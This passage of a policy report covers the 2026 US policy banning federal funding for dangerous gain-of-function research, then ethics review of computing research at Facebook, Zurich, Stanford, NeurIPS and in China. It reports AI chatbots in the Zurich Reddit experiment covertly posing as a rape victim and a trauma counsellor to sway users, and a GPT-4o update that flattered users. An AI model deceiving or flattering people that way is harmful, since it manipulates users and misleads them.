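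NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research two days after the order, according to its *Implementation Update*. On June 18, it issued a second notice, *Implementation Update* (2025), which ended funding for dangerous projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, suspended all other dangerous projects, and ruled out exceptions. Grant holders had until June 30 to check their own work for dangerous projects that NIH had missed.

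NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them involving tuberculosis, according to a report in *Science* that appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a sudden, dangerous epidemic. But the order covered experiments that make a germ resistant to treatment, and tuberculosis researchers often study drug resistance, which may be why officials flagged so many of their projects. Some of the other paused projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly.

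### Seven outcomes in place of a list

The new policy bears the date July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28, according to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. The 12-page text, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), replaces the DURC policies, the P3CO framework and the 2024 policy. Those policies made risky experiments subject to review. The new one bans federal funding for research with a biological agent if the research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes:

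1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or making a vaccine against it less effective
3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues the agent infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

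The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Huxiu reports that some scientists fear such microbes could threaten all life on Earth, while others think a ban is premature.

The ban's second condition is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system can't work properly, and a loss of trade in an important farm product. This condition has to exclude much ordinary microbiology. Biologists often give bacteria resistance to an antibiotic to identify cells that have taken up new DNA. If the bacteria can cause disease and doctors use that antibiotic, the experiment matches the third outcome, and only the second condition keeps it out of the ban.

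The policy covers any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment, and no longer relies on a list of agents. This broad scope puts a burden on microbiologists that officials avoided in 2014, but it also includes coronaviruses and germs that nobody has discovered yet.

A project counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research if it "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. An agency may fund such a project only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure it is not in the banned category. Under the policy, an outcome is potential if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes technically possible but highly unlikely results. The policy does not define "substantial risk", although that phrase separates many of the banned projects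 from those that can go to review.

### A vaccine project under the policy

Suppose a university team wants a federal grant to develop a vaccine against a cattle virus. The team plans to grow the virus for many generations in monkey cells. This method has long been used to weaken viruses in their original host, but it might also make the virus better at infecting primates, including people.

Before applying, the lead researcher has to decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to this in writing. If the researcher attests that it meets neither definition, and neither the university nor the agency disagrees, the project needs no further review under the policy. The researcher in this case decides that the project is potential dangerous gain-of-function research.

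The application then goes to the university's review entity, a committee of at least five people who know enough life science to judge the work and have no conflict of interest. The policy encourages but does not require universities to include local residents, whereas a human subjects board must have a member from outside the institution. The committee and the researcher write an initial risk-benefit analysis together. This probably makes the analysis better informed, but it also means the committee helps write a document it should examine critically. Another university official certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.

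If the agency is interested in funding the project, the committee and the researcher prepare a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment so that it cannot become dangerous gain-of-function research. For example, the team might use cells from a species less closely related to humans, or remove a gene that the virus needs to spread. The plan also includes safeguards such as restricted laboratory access and stronger cybersecurity, but unlike under P3CO, safeguards cannot make a banned experiment acceptable.

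The agency sends these documents to the independent body, which serves the whole government. Its members should include specialists in fields such as molecular biology, medicine, law enforcement and ethics. The body has 90 days to make a recommendation, but this deadline applies only "to the extent practicable". An expedited review for a declared emergency or a project critical to national security should take no more than 30 days.

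NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer be able to grade their own work, Huxiu reports. That is partly true. An agency must now get an outside opinion from a new body before it funds a project of this kind. Unlike the P3CO committee, this body has to publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations. But the agencies set up the body, government officials can sit on it, and it only advises.

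### Audits, the duty to stop and the penalties

The university's committee checks the vaccine project at least once a year after the grant begins, and the researcher has to keep assessing it. If tests showed that the virus might have become dangerous in one of the seven ways, the researcher would have to stop at once and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. The same duty applies to every federally funded life sciences project, including those whose researchers attested that there was no danger.

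This duty partly makes up for the weakness of reviewing a plan, because it relies on evidence that did not exist when the reviewers saw the proposal. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to pause a training run if tests on a checkpoint revealed a dangerous ability that nobody had forecast.

The policy also allows the independent body to audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year, to check for mistakes among the projects that researchers considered safe. The P3CO committee had no such power. If the auditors examined just 300 negative attestations and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were wrong, provided they could recognise mistakes. But the policy sets no minimum, so the body could also audit none.

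Researchers who break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and their institutions can face the same penalties. Agencies must also state in each award that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud law that lets the government recover three times its losses, so a university that knowingly submitted a false certification could owe far more than the grant.

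Failure "to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research" (DGOF stands for dangerous gain-of-function) can also lead to the loss of funding, even if the researcher did not lie. This penalty gives researchers a reason to watch carefully for danger, but also to report every surprising result or choose a safer subject, whether or not the work is dangerous.

### Private money, foreign partners and computer models

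The funding ban does not cover privately funded research. A university that receives federal life sciences money must assess all its life sciences research against the policy and tell its main funding agency each year about any dangerous or potentially dangerous work that someone else pays for. Companies with no federal money do not have to report. The government "strongly" encourages them to adopt equivalent reviews and warns that failure to do so could count against them if they later seek federal funds or contracts.

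The new policy leaves largely the same gap over private research that NIH left in 1976. The officials who wrote it acknowledge the gap and note that a complete ban would need further legislation. An interagency group is due to study how to manage the risks of private research.

The policy is much stricter about foreign partners. It bans federal funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern, and for research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. According to Huxiu, China is one of these countries. The ban depends on where the research takes place and who does it, so it would cover even a study of baker's yeast. In other countries, agencies can fund research that might pose a threat only after they have assessed the risk and the institution's oversight.

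The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves one of these foreign entities. A federally funded team in the United States may develop software that designs new biological agents and use it to design one. The policy applies once the team proposes to make the agent in a laboratory.

Putting the checkpoint there is reasonable, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and much of modern biology depends on software. But the team might publish its design or its software, and someone with private money could then make the agent without any review under the policy. The policy lists an "information hazard" among the possible consequences of research, and researchers have to consider informational risks when they write their attestations, but the ban does not cover this danger when the work is computational.

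The policy calls for the Office of Science and Technology Policy to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects. The policy also gives the group no deadline and no power to examine a model. The office must review the whole policy at least every four years and consider new technologies when it does, but four years is a long time in AI. The ban would not apply to a company that used its own money to train a model on the genomes of dangerous viruses, because the work would be both private and computational.

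### Too permissive or too restrictive

HHS praised the policy, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised to work with researchers and called weighing the benefits and risks of every experiment "the shared responsibility of every scientist."

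The American Society for Microbiology responded that shutting down such broad categories of research "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to American standards. But he told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in safer facilities and better training rather than ban the work. He also found the instructions for weighing risks against benefits too broad and possibly confusing.

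Marc Lipsitch's estimate of the pandemic risk from altered flu viruses had helped make the case for stricter rules. He had cautiously supported the executive order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He was less sure about the policy, and told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy's purpose was "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease.

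The policy's text supports Lipsitch's complaint, though the complaint may sound contradictory. For example, a team that adapts a human virus to mice to test a drug in them is deliberately changing which species the virus infects, so the project matches the fifth outcome. Whether it is banned then depends on whether it "could" have serious consequences for society. A cautious official might say yes because an altered virus can always behave unexpectedly, while a relaxed one might say no because a virus adapted to mice often becomes worse at infecting people. The policy gives neither official a probability or a worked example to go by.

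The policy's treatment of benefits raises a similar problem. The policy states that some research should not take place "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition says that a contribution to vaccines and treatments "should be weighed" against the possible harm. There is little point in weighing the benefit unless a large enough one can take a project out of the banned category, which would make the ban less absolute than it looks.

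Gronvall also told *Science* that researchers cannot always predict the result of an experiment, which is why they run it. That is a fair objection to punishing someone for failing to foresee a danger, but a weaker one to review, because a reviewer can ask what results are plausible without knowing which one will occur.

Experts had called the executive order vague and overly broad in May 2025. The policy added some definitions, but it also covered more research. The order covered research that would "seek or achieve" one of the outcomes, and the policy added research with a substantial risk of achieving one. The policy also extended the sixth outcome from people to animals and plants.

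### The wait for guidance

Much of this vagueness could disappear if agencies published clear guidance with examples. The policy sets two deadlines for guidance. Its opening section allows 180 days, until January 16, 2027, for implementation guidance. A later section gives funding agencies 120 days, until November 17, 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the shorter period. This probably explains why CIDRAP and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) both reported that the policy would start in mid-November.

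Other deadlines fall around the same dates. Agencies had 90 days, until the second half of October, to set up the independent body and 120 days to produce the list of foreign entities of concern. Universities have until January to form their review committees, and a potentially dangerous project cannot go to an agency until its university has the necessary procedures. Some researchers may therefore have to wait even if every agency meets its deadlines.

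NIH will lift its 2025 suspension only when the guidance is out and the independent body exists. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still described the flagged projects as paused. By early December, no guidance under the policy, no list of foreign entities and no names of the body's members had turned up, although agencies may have issued some of these with little publicity. Any project that NIH suspended in June 2025 and has not released has been on hold for more than 17 months.

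## Ethics review of computing research at Facebook, Zurich and Stanford

The new federal policy on dangerous biology leaves out most work done purely on a computer, and for many years human subjects boards saw little of it either. Computer scientists mostly studied machines. Then websites gave them access to millions of people, and some of their systems began to affect people who had never taken part in a study. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues write in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that ethics review has historically been rare in computer science but is spreading, partly because AI researchers now work with psychologists and neuroscientists who are used to it.

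Ethics review of computing research has spread unevenly. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) used a language model to search the papers of two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, for studies that collected new data from people. About 9% of the papers included such a study. Of those, 54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI reported an independent ethics review. Some of the others may have had a review without mentioning it.

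### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds, the stream of friends' posts on the site's main page. Adam Kramer, a Facebook data scientist, wanted to know whether moods spread between people without face-to-face contact. He worked with two Cornell University researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock.

Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. It then hid some of the positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative posts from another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden whenever the feed loaded, though it stayed on the page of the friend who wrote it. Two control groups had posts hidden at random. The researchers counted the emotional words in more than 3 million posts that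 the users wrote.

Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per 1,000 than their control group, and slightly more negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts shifted the other way by a similar amount. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, which could not have been detected in a small sample. Word counts are also a rough measure of mood, since people may copy their friends' tone without feeling any different. An average effect this small suggests that most users were not harmed, but a few, such as people who were already depressed, could have been affected more.

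The users did not know about the experiment. The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014, treated their acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Review boards normally expect far more. Facebook also didn't add research to the uses listed in the policy until four months after the experiment.

Facebook paid for the work itself, so the Common Rule did not bind the company. Cornell's review board could still have examined its own researchers' role. It decided that Hancock was not directly engaged in research on people, because Facebook had run the experiment and he had seen only the results, not data on identifiable users. But the paper credited all three authors with designing the research. The board based its decision on who handled the data, so no committee outside Facebook examined the plan.

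In July 2014, two and a half years after the experiment, the journal added an editorial expression of concern to the paper. The journal's editor accepted that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but worried that the company might not have fully respected informed consent and the right to opt out. Prunkl and colleagues attribute the notice to pressure from other researchers.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues defended the study in *Nature*, warning that the outcry could drive such experiments underground. Facebook was constantly adjusting its feed for commercial reasons, and a change that made people gloomier might have gone unnoticed if nobody had measured and published its effect. The Michigan hospitals that tested a checklist had a similar complaint. This is a good argument against singling out published studies, but it could equally support reviewing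 the tests companies do not publish.

### Review inside technology companies

Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that Facebook later admitted it had gone about the study the wrong way. In October 2014 Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced an internal review process. Studies of particular groups, such as people of a certain age, or of deeply personal matters, such as emotions, would get closer review before they began. The company set up a panel of senior researchers and staff from its engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams.

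Microsoft started its research ethics programme in 2013. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe it in *ESR* as unusually broad because its reviewers consider effects on communities and societies as well as on the people in a study.

Members of an internal panel can read confidential plans and talk to the engineers, and a company can give them the power to stop a project whoever funds it. But the company also employs them and may profit from the research. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, warns that a method can serve a company's goals without being in the best interests of the participants. Companies may also ask people who test new language models to sign confidentiality agreements, and testers who do not understand the legal wording may be afraid to report a problem. Outsiders usually cannot see which studies an internal panel has changed or refused, so they have little basis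 for judging how well it works.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2024 a researcher at the University of Zurich submitted a project to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. The project would study whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, according to The Washington Post (2025). One of its four studies would use chatbots in online forums, including parts of Reddit.

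Swiss law requires approval by a cantonal ethics commission only for research on diseases or on the structure and functioning of the human body. For other studies of people, the University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) offers a voluntary review, which researchers may want if a funder or journal requires it or if they are worried about ethical risks. The policy recognises that a study can harm people who are deceived or do not know they are in it, but it does not require review of such studies.

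The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, a university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The spokesperson added that the committee's assessments were "not legally binding".

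The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

The researchers describe their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft they released anonymously. Software assigned each post at random to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, language models saw only the post. In the personalised treatment, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. In each case the software produced 16 possible replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout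 tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers say that one of them checked every comment for harmful content.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478, after excluding posts that were later deleted. Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%. Human commenters won one about 3% of the time.

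These rates suggest that the models were very persuasive, but the size of their advantage is uncertain because the researchers had to drop more than half of the posts and compared the best of 16 drafts with ordinary members' comments. Profiling the posters made no clear difference, since the gap between 18% and 17% is well within the margin of error. The most intrusive part of the study therefore added little to its main finding, although the researchers could not have known this in advance.

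Some of the comments were more troubling than the plan might suggest. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the volunteer moderators' announcement to the forum's members, lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media found that the researchers falsely stated in their instructions to the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

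### Changes after the Zurich review

According to the CMV Mod Team, the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The researchers had cited a provision for group applications, which lets a team register several studies before settling all the details.

That provision still existed after the scandal. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the committee's guidance from that September, allows a group application to cover studies for up to four years. Researchers must apply again only if a change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", and they decide whether it does. This saves the committee from reviewing every new questionnaire. But if a study already involves deception, its researchers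 could make the deception much worse without changing any answer.

The university has also said that the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers are therefore responsible. Swissinfo quotes its statement that no Zurich researchers or students were working on the Reddit project at the time. But the researchers had told the moderators that the university's review board had approved the study, and had given them an approval number. Even a binding decision would have been hard to enforce against someone who no longer worked at the university, unless it also bound the next employer or the platform.

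In March 2025 the researchers told the moderators what they had done, and the moderators complained to the university. The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but the university thought the risks were minimal and the findings important enough that suppressing them would be disproportionate. The moderators told the forum's members about the study on April 26. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish.

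They had first defended the study by arguing that the subject was too important to leave unstudied, and that telling people about the AI would have made the experiment impossible. These arguments have some merit, since people who know they are in an experiment may react differently, and the risk that someone will use AI to manipulate public debate is serious. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on its members. That method is much safer, but it cannot show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind.

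Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explains in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) how she would have reviewed the plan. She would have asked whether the risks were no greater than those of daily life, whether any other method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge justified going without consent. She would have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission, just as research in a school requires the administration's permission, and to let participants withdraw their data afterwards. She admits she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist.

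The committee did not need to foresee that either. The moderators say they would have refused permission, so following the advice to respect the platform's rules would have kept the study off their forum. The Zurich committee identified the main problem from the plan but could only give advice, unlike the Pennsylvania boards in the Gelsinger case, which had the power to stop a trial but lacked the facts. The committee has since promised stricter review and coordination with online communities. The September 2025 guidance contains no instruction to consult a platform's moderators.

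### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The Facebook and Zurich studies had human subjects, but much AI research has none, so human subjects boards do not normally review it or its long-range effects. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) was an attempt to fill this gap. It began in 2020 with grants from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, which agreed not to release the money until a project had completed the review.

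Researchers submit a statement with their grant proposal, usually a page or more, describing the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also say what principles people in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and how their own design applies them. Bernstein and colleagues added this second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

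The institute first picks the proposals it wants to fund on scientific merit. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each proposal, one from a field close to the project and one from a different field. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the hardest cases, and either clears a project or asks the researchers to respond. The discussion can take several rounds. The panel may end by recommending against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

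For example, one team wanted to build AI tutors and test them in schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, whose data the team would use, and whether software rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team agreed to design the system assuming a teacher would be in the room, to test it with diverse groups of students, and to consult experts on educational equity.

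Another project used AI to analyse images of the Earth for environmental research. Its researchers acknowledged that authoritarian governments could use such models for surveillance, but argued that these governments could already build their own. The panel doubted this and suggested further precautions, but cleared the project without requiring a reply. AI developers can similarly argue that other models already have the same dangerous ability as theirs, and a reviewer needs evidence about those models to judge the argument.

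In its first year the review covered six large grants and 35 smaller "seed" grants. The table shows how often the main issues came up in the seed proposals. The panel's figures include only risks that the researchers had not raised themselves.

| Issue | Researchers' statements | Panel's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Involving a wide range of people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
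| Harmful use by others | 10 | 8 |
| Who is represented in the data or among users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for a human subjects board | 14 | 6 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |

The panel raised a new issue in 26 of the 35 projects, which is fairly good evidence that outside readers notice things researchers miss. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond, and eventually supported all 41.

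### What the Stanford survey can show

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the leaders of the seed projects and found that 58% thought the review had influenced their research design. All were willing to go through the review again, but among those the panel had not asked to respond, 37% would repeat it only if the grant required it.

Researchers often resent ethics review, so their willingness to repeat it matters. But the survey measured opinions, so it cannot show that any project became less harmful. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 projects replied. Nobody had recorded their attitudes beforehand, and a few said they had applied for these grants partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually interested in ethics. They also had a reason to speak well of a process that controlled their funding. Most agreed that the review made public criticism of their project less likely,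 which benefits the researcher even if the project is no safer.

The interviews give a better idea of how much changed. Of 16 researchers, four could name a specific change to their project, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team thought of making privacy its main research question. Six other researchers expected the review to affect work that had barely begun. Another said the panel's comments on data collection came too late because the team already had its data. A stronger study would have asked independent experts to compare each project's design before and after review, without telling them which was which.

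Some researchers wanted more help than the panel gave them. They could think of possible harms but did not know how serious each was or whether the benefits outweighed it. A panel reviewing a frontier training run would have to make the same judgments, with much more at stake.

The ESR still operates. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* requires the statement and lists the panel's recommendations among its selection criteria. After five years of running the ESR, a group of Stanford scholars promoted the approach to the National Science Foundation in its *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024).

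Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, some of whom helped create the ESR, describe it as coaching in *Looking Beyond the IRB* (2025) and do not want to hand its work to human subjects boards. They argue that the boards are already overburdened and that researchers may stop feeling responsible if a regulator makes the decisions for them. They admit that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals would take a great deal of professors' time and could become a perfunctory checklist. The European Research Council uses a similar but more binding process, in which the precautions researchers promise become part of the grant contract when a project raises complex ethical issues.

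A grant condition doesn't bind a company that pays for its own research. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make a similar review part of approving new staff positions. For an AI developer, the obvious equivalent would be to make it part of approving computing time.

### NeurIPS impact statements

The NeurIPS conference tried something similar at the end of the research process. In 2020 it required every submitted paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply.

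Reviewers could not reject a paper because of its impact statement alone, but they could flag ethical concerns. If a flagged paper also had strong technical reviews, the organisers sent it to ethics advisers. The advisers saw 13 of the more than 9,000 papers the conference received that year. Prunkl and colleagues report that four of the 13 were rejected and seven had to revise the statement or remove a problematic data set before acceptance.

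A conference can review work from many universities and companies, while the ESR covers only applicants for certain grants at Stanford. But authors submit papers to a conference after they have finished the work. In 2015 another computing conference, SIGCOMM, received a study of internet censorship whose researchers had used thousands of people's browsers to test access to websites without telling those people. After a long debate, the organisers published it with a note about the ethical problem. Rejecting it would not have helped the people whose browsers had already made the connections.

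Prunkl and colleagues also doubted that authors would write useful statements without training. They cite an earlier British experiment in which nanotechnology researchers applying for a grant were asked to list the risks of their work. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The few who did better had brought in specialists from other fields, as the ESR does with its panel.

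NeurIPS dropped the separate section in 2021 and moved the question into a checklist that authors submit with the paper. NeurIPS still required the checklist in 2025, and it included questions about societal impact and the conference's code of ethics. Authors can answer "no" or "not applicable" if they explain why.

### A ChatGPT update tested on users

A company that changes a product may not want a grant or a publication. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

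OpenAI said it had changed the model's post-training in several ways, including by rewarding answers partly according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like to hear that they are right, and the company concluded that the new signal had probably weakened others that limited flattery. Before the release, the results looked good in automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared how a small share of users responded to the update with how others responded to the existing version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

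In the A/B test, as in Facebook's experiment, a company changed what people saw without asking each of them and measured how they reacted. OpenAI's account mentions no research ethics committee, and no federal rule required one. A lawyer could also argue that the test, like a large training run, was product development rather than research.

An outside reviewer might have taken the expert testers' doubts more seriously, or asked whether a model trained to please people would tell them the truth. But developers change their models often, and a committee that met once a month could not examine every update. OpenAI instead promised to let some users volunteer to test new versions, and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, though the company would still decide when a problem was serious enough.

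## China's ethics review rules for AI research

Chinese rules require ethics review for some AI research, even when a company funds the work itself, whereas OpenAI could test its ChatGPT update without asking an ethics committee. Ten official bodies, including a committee of the Central Military Commission, issued the general rules in September 2023 after the Communist Party's science commission approved them, according to the science ministry's notice (2023). The rules took effect on December 1 that year.

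The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) apply to research and technology development that involves people, personal data or laboratory animals. They also cover other work that may raise ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. A training run on public web pages would normally fall outside the Common Rule, but the Measures could cover it, either because web pages contain a great deal of personal information or because the work may raise one of these risks.

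### A committee inside the company

Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing the ethics of their own research. An organisation in a field such as medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics, a term the 2023 measures do not define. If it has no suitable committee, it must commission one elsewhere to do the review.

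A committee needs at least seven members, including technical experts, people with a background in ethics or law, and members from other organisations. It must include both men and women. Members serve terms of up to five years and can be reappointed. The company provides the staff, office and budget, and must make sure the committee can work independently. At least five members must attend a review meeting, and two thirds of those present must support the decision.

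The project leader sends the committee a plan, an account of the ethical risks and how the team will control them, and an emergency plan. The application also covers funding, conflicts of interest, the sources of any data and, where relevant, consent forms. The committee generally has 30 days to decide once it accepts the application. Two members can review a minimal-risk project, but must pass it to a full meeting if either has doubts. In a public emergency, the committee should finish its review within 72 hours.

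To approve a project, the committee must find that it has scientific and social value, that its risks are reasonable in relation to its benefits, and that its emergency plan is workable. For projects involving data and algorithms, the committee also checks whether the project complies with data protection law and whether the system is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. Unlike the Common Rule, the measures do not exclude long-range effects, and the committee must consider whether achieving the project's goals would benefit society. The measures include no method for weighing that benefit against a small chance of disaster.

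The committee reviews an approved project at least once a year and can suspend or end it. The person in charge must promptly report any change of plan or outside event that may have altered the risks. A developer that found an unexpected dangerous ability in a checkpoint would probably have to tell its committee, although the measures do not mention checkpoints or training runs.

### Second review by outside experts

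Seven kinds of research need a second review, by experts from outside the organisation. Four are biological or medical, such as editing the genes of human embryos. The AI items are:

- "human-computer fusion systems" with a strong effect on people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems with "the ability to mobilize public opinion or channel social awareness"
- "automated decision-making systems with a high degree of autonomy" for situations that involve risks to safety or health

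The organisation's own committee reviews the project first. If it approves, the organisation applies to the provincial authority or national ministry responsible for its industry. That authority appoints a panel of at least five leading specialists in the field, along with experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the organisation's committee may not take part. The panel checks whether the committee followed the rules and assessed the risks reasonably, taking into account "the actual situation of China's S&T development". Two thirds of the panel must vote to approve, and the authority should reply within 30 days.

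The committee then makes the final decision "based on" the panel's opinion. The panel effectively has a veto despite this advisory-sounding wording, because the measures make it a violation to start a listed project that has not passed the second review. The P3CO committee for dangerous pathogens, by contrast, could only make recommendations.

If a company in Shanghai wanted to train a general-purpose chatbot, the item on public opinion would be the most relevant trigger for a second review. It covers research and development, and it applies to what the system can do, whatever the developer intends. The Zurich experiment on Reddit suggests that a general-purpose model can be very persuasive, so on a literal reading most large language models need a second review before the work begins. The company could reply that the item is meant for social media and recommendation systems, which reach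 millions of people at once, and that a model on a server reaches nobody until someone builds a service with it. The measures do not settle which reading is correct.

The other two items fit less well. A general-purpose model might later control a vehicle or a power station, but its developer is not building it for that purpose. "Human-computer fusion" suggests devices such as brain implants. It might also cover a chatbot companion that people depend on emotionally, though the measures do not define the term.

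None of the three AI items on the list is about help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the list has no compute threshold. A project to train a model only to design viruses on a computer, with no audience and no power to act, would probably match none of the three. The developer's own committee would still have to review the project if it posed ethical risks.

### The AI measures of 2026

In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft rules specifically for AI, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). The ministry and nine other departments adopted the final version on March 20, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. They published it in early April, and it took effect immediately. The science ministry still coordinates overall ethics policy, while the industry ministry and other authorities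 handle AI, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation of the final rules. The basic procedure is the same as in 2023, but applicants must now describe how their algorithms work, where the data comes from, how they will test the system and who is likely to use it. The committee assesses the project on human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, record-keeping and privacy. The fairness review covers how the developer selects training data, which is sensible to ask about before training starts.

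The table compares the main points of the draft and the final text.

| Point | Draft, August 2025 | Final version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Organisations with the means to run one | Organisations that need one under the 2023 measures |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected use |
| Privacy | Not a separate criterion | A separate criterion |
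| Outside service centres | No ban on doing both reviews of a project | One centre may not do both |
| Laws named for penalties | The law on scientific progress | Also the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |
| AI work that needs a second review | Three items | The same three items |

The narrower duty to assess risks matters most for frontier AI. A company could describe its chatbot as a tool for translation and homework without mentioning how a terrorist might use it. The committee can still ask about misuse, because it must weigh the project's risks against its benefits, but the draft would have required the applicant to raise it.

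Service centres review projects for companies with no adequate committee of their own. They could help small firms that cannot easily find seven qualified people to form one. But companies choose which centre to commission, so the centres could face the same pressure to please their customers as commercial review boards in the United States.

### Registration in place of the second review

Separately from ethics review, developers in China must put a chatbot or similar public service that could influence public opinion through a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. These rules mainly cover services offered to the public, while ethics review is supposed to start with the research.

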